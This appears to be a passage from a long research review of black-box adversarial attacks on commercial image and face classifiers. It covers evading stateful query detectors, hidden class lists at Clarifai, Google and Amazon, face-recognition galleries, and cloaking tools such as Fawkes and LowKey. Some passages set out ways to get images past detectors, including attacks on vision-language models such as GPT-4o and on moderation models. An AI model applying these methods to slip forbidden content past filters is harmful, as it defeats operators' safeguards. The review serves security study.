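Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the ordinary training images would set off an alarm. Two existing attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one set off 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. Both attacks set off about one alarm per 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

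They then tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries, for example by changing each image's brightness. The most effective disguise came from a neural network that they trained to make the images look different to the detector without changing their labels. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases and set off 97 alarms on average. If the attacker loses an account with each alarm, they need about 97 accounts for one adversarial example.

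An attacker who wants to keep a single account could avoid the alarms by waiting until the service deletes the stored queries. If the service keeps them for 100 hours, 97 waits take 9,700 hours, or more than 13 months. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images, but this raises the cost from about $20 to about $1,500. Both calculations assume, in the attacker's favor, that the attacker knows when an alarm is about to occur.

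The detector also raises false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly report 1,000 of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) and derived upper limits on the share of attacks that such detectors can catch.

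*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four detectors, including the one from 2019, and found each highly vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. Modifying the detectors in several ways did not solve the problem.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a new detector and reports that the adapted attack from 2023 still succeeds against it, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image, which it argues defeats the purpose of an adversarial example. That is reasonable if the image has to look untouched, but someone who uploads forbidden pictures may not care. In the test on the commercial nudity detector, the changes were noticeable but the content of the pictures stayed the same. The finding that the attack needs so much noise also comes from the designers' own tests, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner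 had likewise found their detector secure against the disguises they tried.

None of these detectors can stop a transfer attack, because it doesn't make a series of queries for them to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with a form of adversarial training that uses examples made on several other models. This reduced the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

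### What operators allow

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how much access outsiders have to their models. Their survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, ran from April to July 2023 and had 271 participants, whom they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About 15% worked in healthcare and 14% in cybersecurity. The most common answers about third-party access were:

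| What third parties can do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Send queries and see outputs, but not the training data or the model | 32.8% |
| None of these | 25.1% |
| Send queries, but not see outputs | 7.4% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

The 7.4% of respondents who accept queries but show no outputs come closest to the setting of the no-feedback attacker. They are about 20 people, or one in ten of those who gave complete answers. This setting is therefore much less common than one where the model returns outputs.

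The figure may be too high as a measure of missing feedback, because the survey covered access to outputs, not their consequences, and some of these 20 models may reveal their answers indirectly. It may also be too low, because some of the 25.1% who reported no access at all may run models that outsiders can reach through a third party, like the malware classifier described by Suya and colleagues.

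Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries outsiders could send. Of the participants, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8% set the limit between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by eight of the eleven query attacks in the literature survey used for comparison. Those attacks would also work on models with higher limits or no limit. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit within the limits reported by about 24% of participants.

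Neither access to outputs nor the number of permitted queries was significantly related to participants' knowledge of AI security or company size. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access and query limits may differ because of the business model, application or industry, but they did not analyse these factors. The survey therefore cannot show whether hidden outputs are more common in medicine or malware detection than elsewhere.

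The answers describe what practitioners believe about their own systems. The sample leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers. Grosse and colleagues estimate the margin of error at about 6%, but this does not account for how they recruited participants.

### What attackers do

Even when feedback is available, attackers may not use it as researchers expect. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or calculating gradients.

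Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the network gave uncertain results for about 9,000 websites, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and could still get past a modern detector.

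This sample contains only websites about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss a good adversarial example, which would make the detector confidently wrong. It also covers just one company and one month. The incident database may miss attacks too, because victims may not notice them or may decide not to report them. The researchers answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

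*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, did find some cases of attackers evading classifiers in practice. But a report of evasion does not show that the attacker used a technique from the research literature. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known "real-world" attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who would carry out such attacks maliciously.

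Simple methods can also need fewer queries. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. They argue that researchers should count this human expertise as part of what an attack requires. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

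An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still need feedback. The contest winners used the detector's answers hundreds of times. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests them and keeps the best. This method fails if the attacker can't find out which change was best.

Other attackers need neither feedback nor a surrogate. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites the view that the most practical attacks are simple, blind changes to the traffic, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model. Like the attacker Richards and colleagues assumed, this attacker sees no outputs, but it does not collect a dataset, train a surrogate with the target's architecture or run PGD on it. Defenders who test their classifiers only against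 transfer attacks could miss these simpler attacks.

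## Class lists that commercial APIs do not publish

The third premise of the 2021 threat model is that the attacker does not know the class list. Richards and colleagues supported it partly by pointing out that companies with commercial APIs do not always disclose every class their models recognise, or exactly how many there are. For many of Clarifai's models, the documentation gave only a lower bound on the number of classes and no complete list. They considered this relatively common among commercial services.

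### What an operator can hide

An operator can hide the class names, the number of classes, or all but the top few class scores. How much each of these matters depends on the attacker's goal.

A targeted attacker has to know that the class they want exists, but the other names matter less to them.

An untargeted attacker can define success without knowing the target's class names, but the attack may still fail because the attacker doesn't know them. PGD on a surrogate tends to push an image towards the nearest wrong class. In the example from the first section, the cat logit is 3 and the lynx logit is 2. A perturbation that lowers the cat logit by 0.6 and raises the lynx logit by 0.6 changes the surrogate's label to "lynx". If the target has the same logits but no lynx class, it still labels the image "cat", because the cat logit is 2.4 and the next highest, fox, is 0.

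The number of classes is useful to an attacker mainly for judging how complete a partial list is. Someone who has collected 6,000 class names from a service that advertises more than 11,000 knows that more than 5,000 are missing.

Hidden scores are mainly a problem for targeted attackers. The correct label usually starts at the top, so an untargeted attacker can watch its score fall. The label that a targeted attacker wants may start in 500th place, and the attacker sees no progress until that label enters the top few, even if the operator has published every class name.

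### Clarifai

Clarifai's general image recognition model can attach many labels, which the company calls concepts, to one picture. Clarifai advertises more than 11,000 concepts, but on another page it lists more than 10,000. Its documentation from about 2019 or 2020 already gave the figure of more than 11,000, which fits the description by Richards and colleagues.

A caller sees only a small part of the list at a time. According to Clarifai's developer guide *Prediction Parameters*, the API returns 20 concepts by default and at most 200. That maximum is less than 2% of the 11,000 concepts on the list. Customers who need more than 200 have to contact support.

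But the guide also names a separate endpoint, an address for one type of request, that returns a model's entire list of concepts. This endpoint existed well before the 2021 paper. In an older version of the guide, sample answers from the general model dated June 2017 already contain its address.

The endpoint also seems to cover the general model. In an undated Stack Overflow question, *on clarifai api does the general models have static concept ids*, kbogtob reported that the endpoint returned all of that model's available outputs. Each entry had a name, an ID and sometimes a definition, such as "Adriatic" with a description of the sea. A Clarifai employee answered a question about the IDs and did not dispute the rest.

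Richards and colleagues may have described the documentation correctly, since it gave a lower bound on the number of classes and no list. But anyone with an account could apparently download the general model's list with a single request, which makes Clarifai a weak example of undisclosed classes. The company's other models may differ. In 2026, Clarifai's *Manage Models* still explained how outside users can look up the company's own models with an access token, but it is unclear whether the endpoint still returns the general model's full list.

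An attacker who has no class list could still find out whether a class exists, because the API also lets callers request the scores of particular concepts by name. It returns an error if the model has none of the requested concepts and reports a mixed success if it has only some. A targeted attacker who knows the right name could presumably also follow the score of a class that ranks far below the top 200, so the limit on returned concepts would hide little from them.

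Clarifai's scores also differ from the softmax probabilities in the first section. In one sample response to a photograph of a train, "train" scores 0.999, "railway" 0.998, "transportation system" 0.996 and "station" 0.993. These four scores add up to almost 4, whereas softmax probabilities add up to 1 across all classes. An attacker therefore cannot subtract the visible scores from 1 to find the total score of the hidden classes.

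This also makes the goal of an untargeted attack less clear. If the attacker lowers the score for "train" until "railway" ranks first, the top label has changed, but a search of a photo collection for railways will still find the picture. The attacker has to decide which labels must disappear, which is easier if they know which related labels exist.

### Google Cloud Vision

Google discloses less than Clarifai. Firebase's *Image Labeling*, a guide for app developers using Google's image labelling, gives the number of labels as "10,000+" and lists 60 examples in 20 categories, including "Comet", "Wood Stain" and "Santa Claus". Suya and colleagues write that there are tens of thousands of labels, drawn from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of things and concepts. They think scores for all of them would hardly help ordinary users. If so, Google has a reason unrelated to security for leaving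 out the low scores.

Outsiders have published much of the list. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, counted the labels that Google's service had given to 542,855,525 images between 2015 and 2019. It found 16,528 distinct labels and published them all in a file that anyone can download. Images had about eight labels on average, and the most common label, "person", appeared on 14% of images.

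The count of 16,528 may differ from the size of Google's class list at any one time. Google may have added and removed labels over the five years, so the count may include labels that were never in use at the same time. It may also omit labels for things that rarely appear in the news, because the images came from news coverage.

A smaller attempt shows what it costs to collect the labels from scratch. Mathew (2023), in *Google Cloud Vision API Class List*, wrote that Google does not publish its list anywhere and tried to reconstruct it for Nyckel, a company that sells custom image classifiers. He proceeded as follows:

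1. He took random links from LAION-400M, a public collection of links to images on the web, and removed small images and dead links.
2. He sent the remaining images to Google's service, about 80,000 per hour.
3. He recorded every label that he had not seen before, and plotted the number of distinct labels against the number of images.

Mathew hoped the curve would flatten, which would mean few labels were left to find. It was still rising when he stopped after more than 400,000 images, several hours and several hundred dollars. He nevertheless concluded from its shape that he had found a large majority of the labels, and published them.

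Mathew's list contradicts GDELT's on one label, "car". He reported that Google did not have it, but GDELT had counted it on 28.8 million images, or 5.3% of the total. At that rate, about 21,000 of Mathew's images should have received the label, so he is very unlikely to have missed it by chance. Either Google had changed its labels since 2019, or one of the lists had a mistake. Mathew also had a commercial interest in the gaps, because he recommended Nyckel to readers whose categories Google does not cover.

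An attacker who relies on such a list may therefore target a label that no longer exists. But the attacker can compare the two lists without sending Google any images. Even an attacker without feedback can make a good guess at the class list for Google's service.

### Amazon Rekognition

Amazon publishes the complete list of labels for Rekognition, its image recognition service. On 16 July 2021, the company's cloud computing division, AWS, announced that customers could view, search and download the list and request new labels (AWS, 2021). Richards and colleagues presented their paper four months later.

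An answer on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post, seems to contradict this. In *rekognition label hierarchy*, a respondent wrote that AWS shares the list case by case and does not make it public. The forum gives no exact date, but in April 2024 it listed the answer as three years old, so it probably predates the announcement. In a later answer on the forum, another respondent linked to version 3.0 of the downloadable list.

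AWS presented the list as a way for customers to find the labels relevant to their applications. In Mathew's example, a used-car marketplace that wants to sort photographs by vehicle type has to know whether the service distinguishes sedans from hatchbacks. A company that sells a ready-made classifier therefore has a commercial reason to disclose its classes.

An organisation that uses a classifier only for its own purposes has no such reason. The openness of Amazon's service is not evidence that outsiders could obtain a police watchlist or the malware family names used by a private classifier. If Clarifai had disclosed nothing, that would not have been good evidence that they couldn't.

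### What a published list leaves out

A list can become outdated. AWS added more than 600 labels to Rekognition in a single update. Clarifai changes its models regularly, and the employee who answered kbogtob said that a new version may have different concepts. Customers can keep using an older version, so an attacker may have the list for the current version while the victim uses an older one.

A list may also omit classes that a company is still testing. Richards and colleagues mention "phantom" deployments, in which a company runs a hidden feature before releasing it. An attacker cannot discover such a class from the API's answers if the API never returns it. In a softmax classifier, a hidden class could still take probability from the visible ones and so affect which of them an attack has to overcome.

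Even a complete and current class list contains only names, but training a surrogate requires labelled images. In its description of *general-image-recognition-vit*, last updated in April 2022, Clarifai reports about 10,000 concepts and 20 million images from an internal dataset, and identifies the architecture as a vision transformer. This supports Richards and colleagues' assumption that companies are more willing to discuss their models than to share their data.

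An attacker who wanted 500 pictures for each of 11,000 concepts would have to collect 5.5 million. Richards and colleagues point out that some production models have as many as 100 million classes, which would require 50 billion pictures at 500 per class. They conclude that an attacker probably could not model every class, though they did not test lists of this size.

Most attackers would not need to learn the full class list. Someone who wants to hide a train from Clarifai's model needs classes that resemble trains, but hardly needs to distinguish the 500 or more kinds of food that the company's food model recognises. A long class list is a greater obstacle for an attacker who has to mislead the classifier on many subjects, or who doesn't know which classes resemble the one they want to avoid.

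### Estimating the classes not yet seen

An attacker who receives labels from an API can estimate how many classes have not yet appeared, using the methods ecologists use to estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 randomly chosen pictures and receives one label for each. The answers contain 200 distinct labels, of which 60 appear once and 30 appear twice.

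The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next picture will produce a new label. It divides the number of labels seen once by the number of answers:

60 / 1,000 = 6%.

If any one of the 1,000 answers had come last, its label would have been new to the attacker only when none of the other 999 answers had the same label. This is true of 60 answers. In Mathew's experiment, the equivalent quantity is the slope of his curve, the number of new labels per additional picture.

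A low probability of new labels does not mean that few labels are left, because many rare classes can share a small probability. The Chao1 method therefore estimates the number of classes. If d is the number of distinct labels, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the estimate is

d + f₁² / (2f₂) = 200 + 60² / (2 × 30) = 260.

The attacker should expect at least 60 more classes. The formula follows from the chances that a class appears zero, one or two times in the sample. If a class appears λ times on average in samples of this size, these chances are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding each of them over all classes gives the expected number of unseen classes, the expected f₁ and the expected f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen classes is at least the square of the expected f₁ divided by twice the expected f₂.

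The two sides are equal only if every class is equally common. If some classes are much rarer than others, the true number can be far higher than 260. A commercial service is likely to have such uneven classes. Clarifai describes the distribution of classes in its training images as long-tailed, meaning that a few classes are very common and many are rare.

Sending more random pictures is an inefficient way to find rare classes. If 60 unseen classes have a combined probability of 6%, they average 0.1% each. A class with that probability has a 37% chance of remaining unseen after 1,000 pictures and a 0.7% chance after 5,000. An attacker who only wants to know whether a classifier recognises lynxes would do better to send a few pictures of lynxes.

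Both estimates assume that the pictures are drawn at random from one source and that the labels are independent. Holiday photographs would give different results from news photographs. When a service returns several labels per picture, the labels are not independent, because some, such as "train" and "station", tend to appear together. The attacker should then count the pictures that received each label and use the total number of pictures, rather than labels, as the sample size.

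A no-feedback attacker cannot make either estimate, because both require the target's outputs. The attacker can download a list that someone else has compiled, as with Google's labels, but probably nobody has compiled one for a classifier that only its owner can query.

### Two attacks without a class list

Researchers have attacked commercial services without having their full class lists. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial examples on several ImageNet classifiers at once and sent them to Clarifai. A perturbation that misleads several surrogates is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge whether the labels it returned were close in meaning to the one they had aimed for.

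Clarifai gave many of the altered pictures labels unrelated to their content. Targeted attacks were harder, but in some cases Clarifai's labels resembled the intended class. Attacks could therefore transfer even though the class list was unknown. However, because labels were compared by meaning, the success rate is partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers needed Clarifai's answers to measure it.

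Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked Google Cloud Vision with queries instead. Like many label-only attacks, theirs starts from a picture that already has the desired label, but it also uses the scores of the labels that the service returns:

1. Start with a picture of a dog, for which the service returns "dog".
2. Make it slightly more like the original picture, for instance one of skiers, while "dog" remains among the returned labels.
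3. Use the score for "dog" to estimate which small changes would raise it, and apply them.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the picture looks like the original but the service still returns "dog".

The attacker needs the name of only one class, which the API returns for the first picture, and does not need the rest of the list or the number of classes. Hidden scores are not a problem either, because the API's output shows the desired label from the first picture onward.

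The top-score attack that Suya and colleagues adapted succeeded much more often than the 2018 attack as the number of queries approached the limit of 100,000, so the 2018 attack is a poor guide to what is possible now.

An undisclosed class list is a minor obstacle for an attacker who receives the target model's answers. It is more serious for an attacker who receives none, because that attacker cannot test whether a label exists or start from a picture that the model has already labelled.

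### Models that answer in free text

A growing number of commercial models describe pictures in sentences and have no fixed class list. Clarifai's platform, for example, now also offers GPT-4o and other OpenAI models that accept images and return text. Such vision-language models write an answer one token, or piece of text, at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible answers to list.

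Many of these answers mean the same thing. "A cat on a sofa" and "a tabby resting on a couch" can describe the same picture equally correctly, so counting distinct answers reveals little about what the model can recognise. If 1,000 pictures produced 1,000 different descriptions, the Good–Turing probability of a new one would be 100%, and the form of Chao1 above would involve dividing by zero.

An attacker does not need a class list to mislead such a model. They can choose a second picture instead of a wrong label and try to make the model describe the first picture as if it were the second. The attacker can use public image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers, as surrogates. Pictures with similar content get similar numbers, so the attacker changes the first picture within the perturbation budget until its numbers resemble those of the second.

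*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) uses this approach with several encoders and compares randomly chosen parts of the pictures instead of only the whole. It reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attacker does not need the target's answers to make the picture. The success rate depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match, and newer models may react differently.

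An operator can still give a free-text model a class list. A company that moderates uploads might instruct the model to answer only "allow", "review" or "block", and have its software ignore anything else. An attacker who knows which commercial model the company uses would not know the names or definitions of these three classes, because they exist only in the company's instructions. But an attacker who wants a forbidden picture to pass could guess that the model must classify it as harmless, whatever the company calls that class.

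## Private models and data in biometric recognition

A face recognition system compares a new photograph with stored photographs of known people, so it has no fixed list of classes, and the operator can add or remove people without retraining the model. Richards and colleagues named biometric recognition as a field where their threat model occurs, but they gave only one reference for it and took their detailed examples from medicine and malware. Their claim fits a hidden camera that checks faces against a watchlist much better than a phone that unlocks for its owner's face.

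### How a system compares two faces

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe how deployed systems process a photograph:

1. A detector finds the face and five landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.
2. The software rotates, scales and crops the photograph so that the landmarks sit in standard positions. This step is called alignment.
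3. A neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for photographs of the same person.
4. The system calculates the similarity of two embeddings and reports a match if it reaches a threshold.

The usual measure for two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

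The threshold determines the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches. Parlayıcı and colleagues used 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs, and set the threshold so that 1% of the pairs would match. For four widely used models, this gave thresholds of 0.179, 0.271, 0.288 and 0.467. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore a match for three of these models but not for the fourth. An attacker who sees only a surrogate's similarities doesn't know how far the target's similarity has to fall to avoid a match.

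### The gallery as a class list

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two tasks. Verification determines whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Identification determines who someone is by comparing a new photograph, called the probe, with a gallery of photographs of people whose names the operator knows.

In verification, such as unlocking a phone, the attacker knows the only class that matters, which is the identity they claim. They also see whether the attempt succeeds. Two premises of the 2021 threat model therefore do not hold for verification.

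In identification, the gallery serves as the class list: the system returns either a name from the gallery or "no match". The people in the gallery need not appear in the embedding model's training data. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025) calls this open-set recognition and considers it necessary in most real applications. A surrogate can therefore produce useful embeddings even if its training data includes no one from the target's gallery.

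The size of the gallery affects how often the system confuses a stranger with someone in it. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million per comparison. A stranger compared with 10,000 enrolled people escapes every false match with a probability of (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match is about 1%. It grows quickly with the gallery:

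| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match for one stranger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |

If 5,000 strangers pass a camera with a gallery of 10,000, the operator should expect about 50 false alerts.

Real comparisons are not independent, since a gallery may contain siblings or several photographs of one person. But dependence alone cannot raise the chance above 10,000 × 0.000001 = 1%. A greater concern is that the false match rate itself may be wrong for the people or photographs in question. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 300 pairs of different people on Face++, a commercial face recognition service, at the threshold its documentation gives for a false match rate of 0.1%. The service matched 1.7% of them. This is only five pairs, but if a nominal rate of one in a million were off by the same factor of 17, the stranger's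 chance of a false match would be about 16%.

An operator with a million people in the gallery needs a false match rate of about one in 100 million to keep the chance of a false match in each search at 1%. This requires a higher threshold, which also makes it easier for enrolled people to avoid a match. Some operators do not rely on a threshold alone. Cherepanova and colleagues note that police departments often compile a list of suspects, so someone who is no longer the best match may still be among the first 50.

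### Avoiding a match and passing as someone else

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and Ana, who is in the gallery, walks past the camera. Her new photograph has a similarity of 0.62 with her enrolled photograph, 0.21 with Ben's and 0.05 with Carla's.

An unknown class list is a small obstacle for Ana if she wants to avoid a match. She has to lower her similarity score from 0.62 to below 0.40. For this she needs a surrogate model and photographs of herself, but she doesn't need to know that Ben and Carla are enrolled. If the gallery contains several photographs of her, the similarity has to fall below the threshold for all of them. She may not know whether she is in the gallery, but she can prepare as if she were.

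To pass as Ben, the attacker has to raise her match score from 0.21 to above 0.40, which requires a photograph of Ben and the knowledge that he is enrolled. If she only wants to pass as anyone in an unknown gallery, she has no particular embedding to aim for. She could still hope for a false match, which has a chance of about 1% in a gallery of 10,000. If 70 strangers try, the chance that at least one gets a false match is about 50%, but guards at a door may not allow that many attempts.

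A person who passes as someone else may still be matched to their own photograph. If Ana raises her similarity score with Ben to 0.45 but still scores 0.42 against her own photograph, the system lists both names. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, give this as a reason not to rely on impersonation for privacy.

### What outsiders cannot see

Operators have strong legal reasons to keep face data private. Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, prohibits the use of biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 requires private companies to obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. It also forbids them to sell the scan and allows people to sue over violations.

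These laws can restrict access to the model as well as the data. Clearview AI sells face recognition to police forces. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company collected more than three billion photographs from the internet. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under BIPA and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States. It would now be harder for an outsider to become a customer.

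Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, and the answer could reveal whether they are enrolled in its biometric gallery. Police forces in the EU come under separate rules that allow them to refuse such requests in some cases.

Police watchlists are usually not public. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the size of the watchlist for its live face recognition deployments, but not the names. An attacker can use the size in the calculation above, but cannot tell whom to imitate. The contents of Clearview's gallery are easier to guess. Outsiders cannot download it, but its photographs come from the public web, so anyone whose face appears there has reason to assume they are in the gallery.

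Vendors also protect their algorithms. Developers submit compiled software instead of source code to NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST runs the software on photographs it does not release to them and publishes the error rates. Outsiders can therefore learn how accurate an algorithm is without learning its parameters or architecture. The version a developer submits may differ from the one it sells. This evidence supports the premise that models are private, but weakens the assumption of Richards and colleagues that the attacker knows the architecture.

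### What outsiders can obtain

Training data is much less secret than galleries. Shan and colleagues trained their models on two public datasets: VGGFace2, with 3.14 million photographs of 8,631 people, and WebFace, with about 500,000 photographs of roughly 10,000 people. Cherepanova and colleagues used MS-Celeb-1M, with more than five million photographs of over 85,000 people. An attacker may also skip training and use a ready-made model. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested three from InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project.

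An attacker who uses such a model still has to guess the target's architecture, and a wrong guess can weaken the attack. Cherepanova and colleagues altered gallery photographs with one model and measured how often other models still found the right person among the 50 closest matches. When they altered the photographs using one 50-layer network, that network found the right person in only 0.4% of cases, but a network with a different design and training loss still did so in 53.0%. Using four networks at once reduced the rate to between 2.4% and 4.2% for networks outside the group. However, all the networks were trained on the same data, which is the advantage that Richards and colleagues criticised.

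Anyone can also pay for commercial face recognition. Amazon Rekognition and Face++ return similarity scores, and Wang and colleagues used match thresholds of 80% and 74% respectively. Customers choose the photographs in their own gallery, so Ana could enrol one of herself and test how well an altered version avoids matching it. This would give her feedback on the vendor's model, but not on another customer's gallery or threshold. If the police use a different vendor, the service she paid for is only another surrogate for their model.

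### Photographs that people alter once

People who use photo-cloaking tools come closest to the no-feedback attacker. They slightly alter their photographs before posting them, hoping to make them unusable for face recognition companies. A company may copy the photographs into its gallery, but the users don't see what its model does with them.

In security research terms, the user here is the attacker and the company is the defender. Cloaking is a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack, because it alters photographs that go into the gallery or the training data and leaves the probe, such as a picture from a surveillance camera, unaltered.

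Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues released in 2020, uses a surrogate to alter, or "cloak", each photograph so that its embedding moves towards that of a very different person. A recognition system built on the cloaked photographs then associates the user's name with the wrong embeddings and fails to recognise an unaltered photograph of the user. To test this on three commercial services, Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one of the paper's authors and tried to identify the same person in 32 others. For the "robust" cloaks, they used a surrogate hardened by adversarial training.

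| Service | Failed to recognise the author, ordinary cloak | Failed to recognise the author, robust cloak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

Without cloaks, all three services recognised the author every time. The test involved only one person, but it shows how much the choice of surrogate can matter. Shan and colleagues could see that the ordinary cloak had failed on Face++, but a user whose photographs end up in an unknown company's gallery cannot see whether their cloak has failed.

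Fawkes was also less effective when the model had fewer people to choose from. It prevented recognition in 68% of cases with two people, compared with over 99% with more than six. When there are few options, the user's own name may still be the closest match. This limitation applies to classifiers that must name someone, whereas a system with a threshold can return "no match" even if its gallery contains only one person.

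LowKey, a tool that Cherepanova and colleagues released in 2021, alters a photograph to move its embedding as far as possible from the original while limiting visible damage. It uses four surrogate models and includes detection and alignment in its calculations. It also makes the changes work on a slightly blurred copy, so that smoothing the photograph does not remove them.

Cherepanova and colleagues criticised the commercial tests of Fawkes for using a gallery of only 50 photographs. In their own test, they used photographs of 530 celebrities and treated 100 of them as users of a cloaking tool. For Amazon, they added a million photographs of other people to the gallery. The table gives the share of probes that the services still identified correctly.

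| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery photographs | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes thus gave almost no protection against a police officer willing to look through 50 faces. LowKey's results are stronger evidence that a cloak can transfer to an unknown commercial model, because the test was much larger and users could prepare their photographs without any output from the services.

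### The reply to Fawkes and LowKey

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that even if altering photographs defeats current services, it does not protect anyone for long. A user has to alter a photograph before the company copies it and cannot change the copy afterwards, while the company can choose its model later. The alteration therefore has to work against every model the company might use for as long as the user's face stays recognisable.

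They tested two ways for a company to exploit this. In the first, the company runs public photographs through the cloaking tool and trains its model to recognise people in both the original and cloaked versions. It doesn't need to know how the tool works. Before this training, the model misidentified cloaked users in 55% to 77% of cases, compared with 8% for other people. Afterwards, its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than average. A separate detector found cloaked photographs with a precision and recall of 99.8%, so it missed very few and raised very few false alarms.

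A face recognition developer can also overcome tools that alter photos to prevent recognition by waiting for a better model. The April 2021 version of Fawkes always caused errors on the model it used as a surrogate, but failed against a newer model, MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that researchers had adapted to faces.

These examples give only limited evidence that waiting for newer models defeats the tools. MagFace appeared a month before that version of Fawkes, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so a company would not have had to wait. The results mainly show that the tools failed on some models that their designers had not used. An experiment with ordinary photographs tests the effect of time more directly. Adversarial examples made on a group of models from 2015 transferred well to other models of that period but had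 almost no effect on much later ones.

Updating the tool does not protect photographs that a company has already copied. When a user cloaked half of their photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate of the new version's surrogate model fell from 100% to 6%. A single unaltered photograph also weakened the protection considerably. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that even a perfect tool could not protect most people, because unaltered photographs of them are already online.

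The experiments used curated datasets and only one cloaking user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. But they also favoured the user, because all photographs were already aligned, so the cloak did not have to survive unknown processing, and because only the best match counted.

Some face search engines are open to the public, so a user could get better feedback by uploading a new photograph of themselves and checking whether the engine finds their cloaked ones. This would help them choose a cloak for future photographs, but it would not fix the cloaks on photographs they have already posted.

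The argument about timing does not apply to evasion attacks, because someone who alters their appearance before passing a camera acts after the operator has chosen a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this order favours the attacker. But without feedback, the attacker cannot adapt to the model by testing it.

### Tests since 2025

Wang and colleagues later tested Fawkes and two other older cloaking tools on Amazon's service and Face++, and found that most cloaked photographs still matched the originals. They blame updates to the services, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot rerun the earlier versions to check. They also propose a rival method, which replaces the face with a similar-looking one that has a different identity.

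Ordinary processing can weaken a cloak too. Wang and colleagues report that mild JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, reduced the effect of Fawkes. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) points out that diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images, can also remove protective changes.

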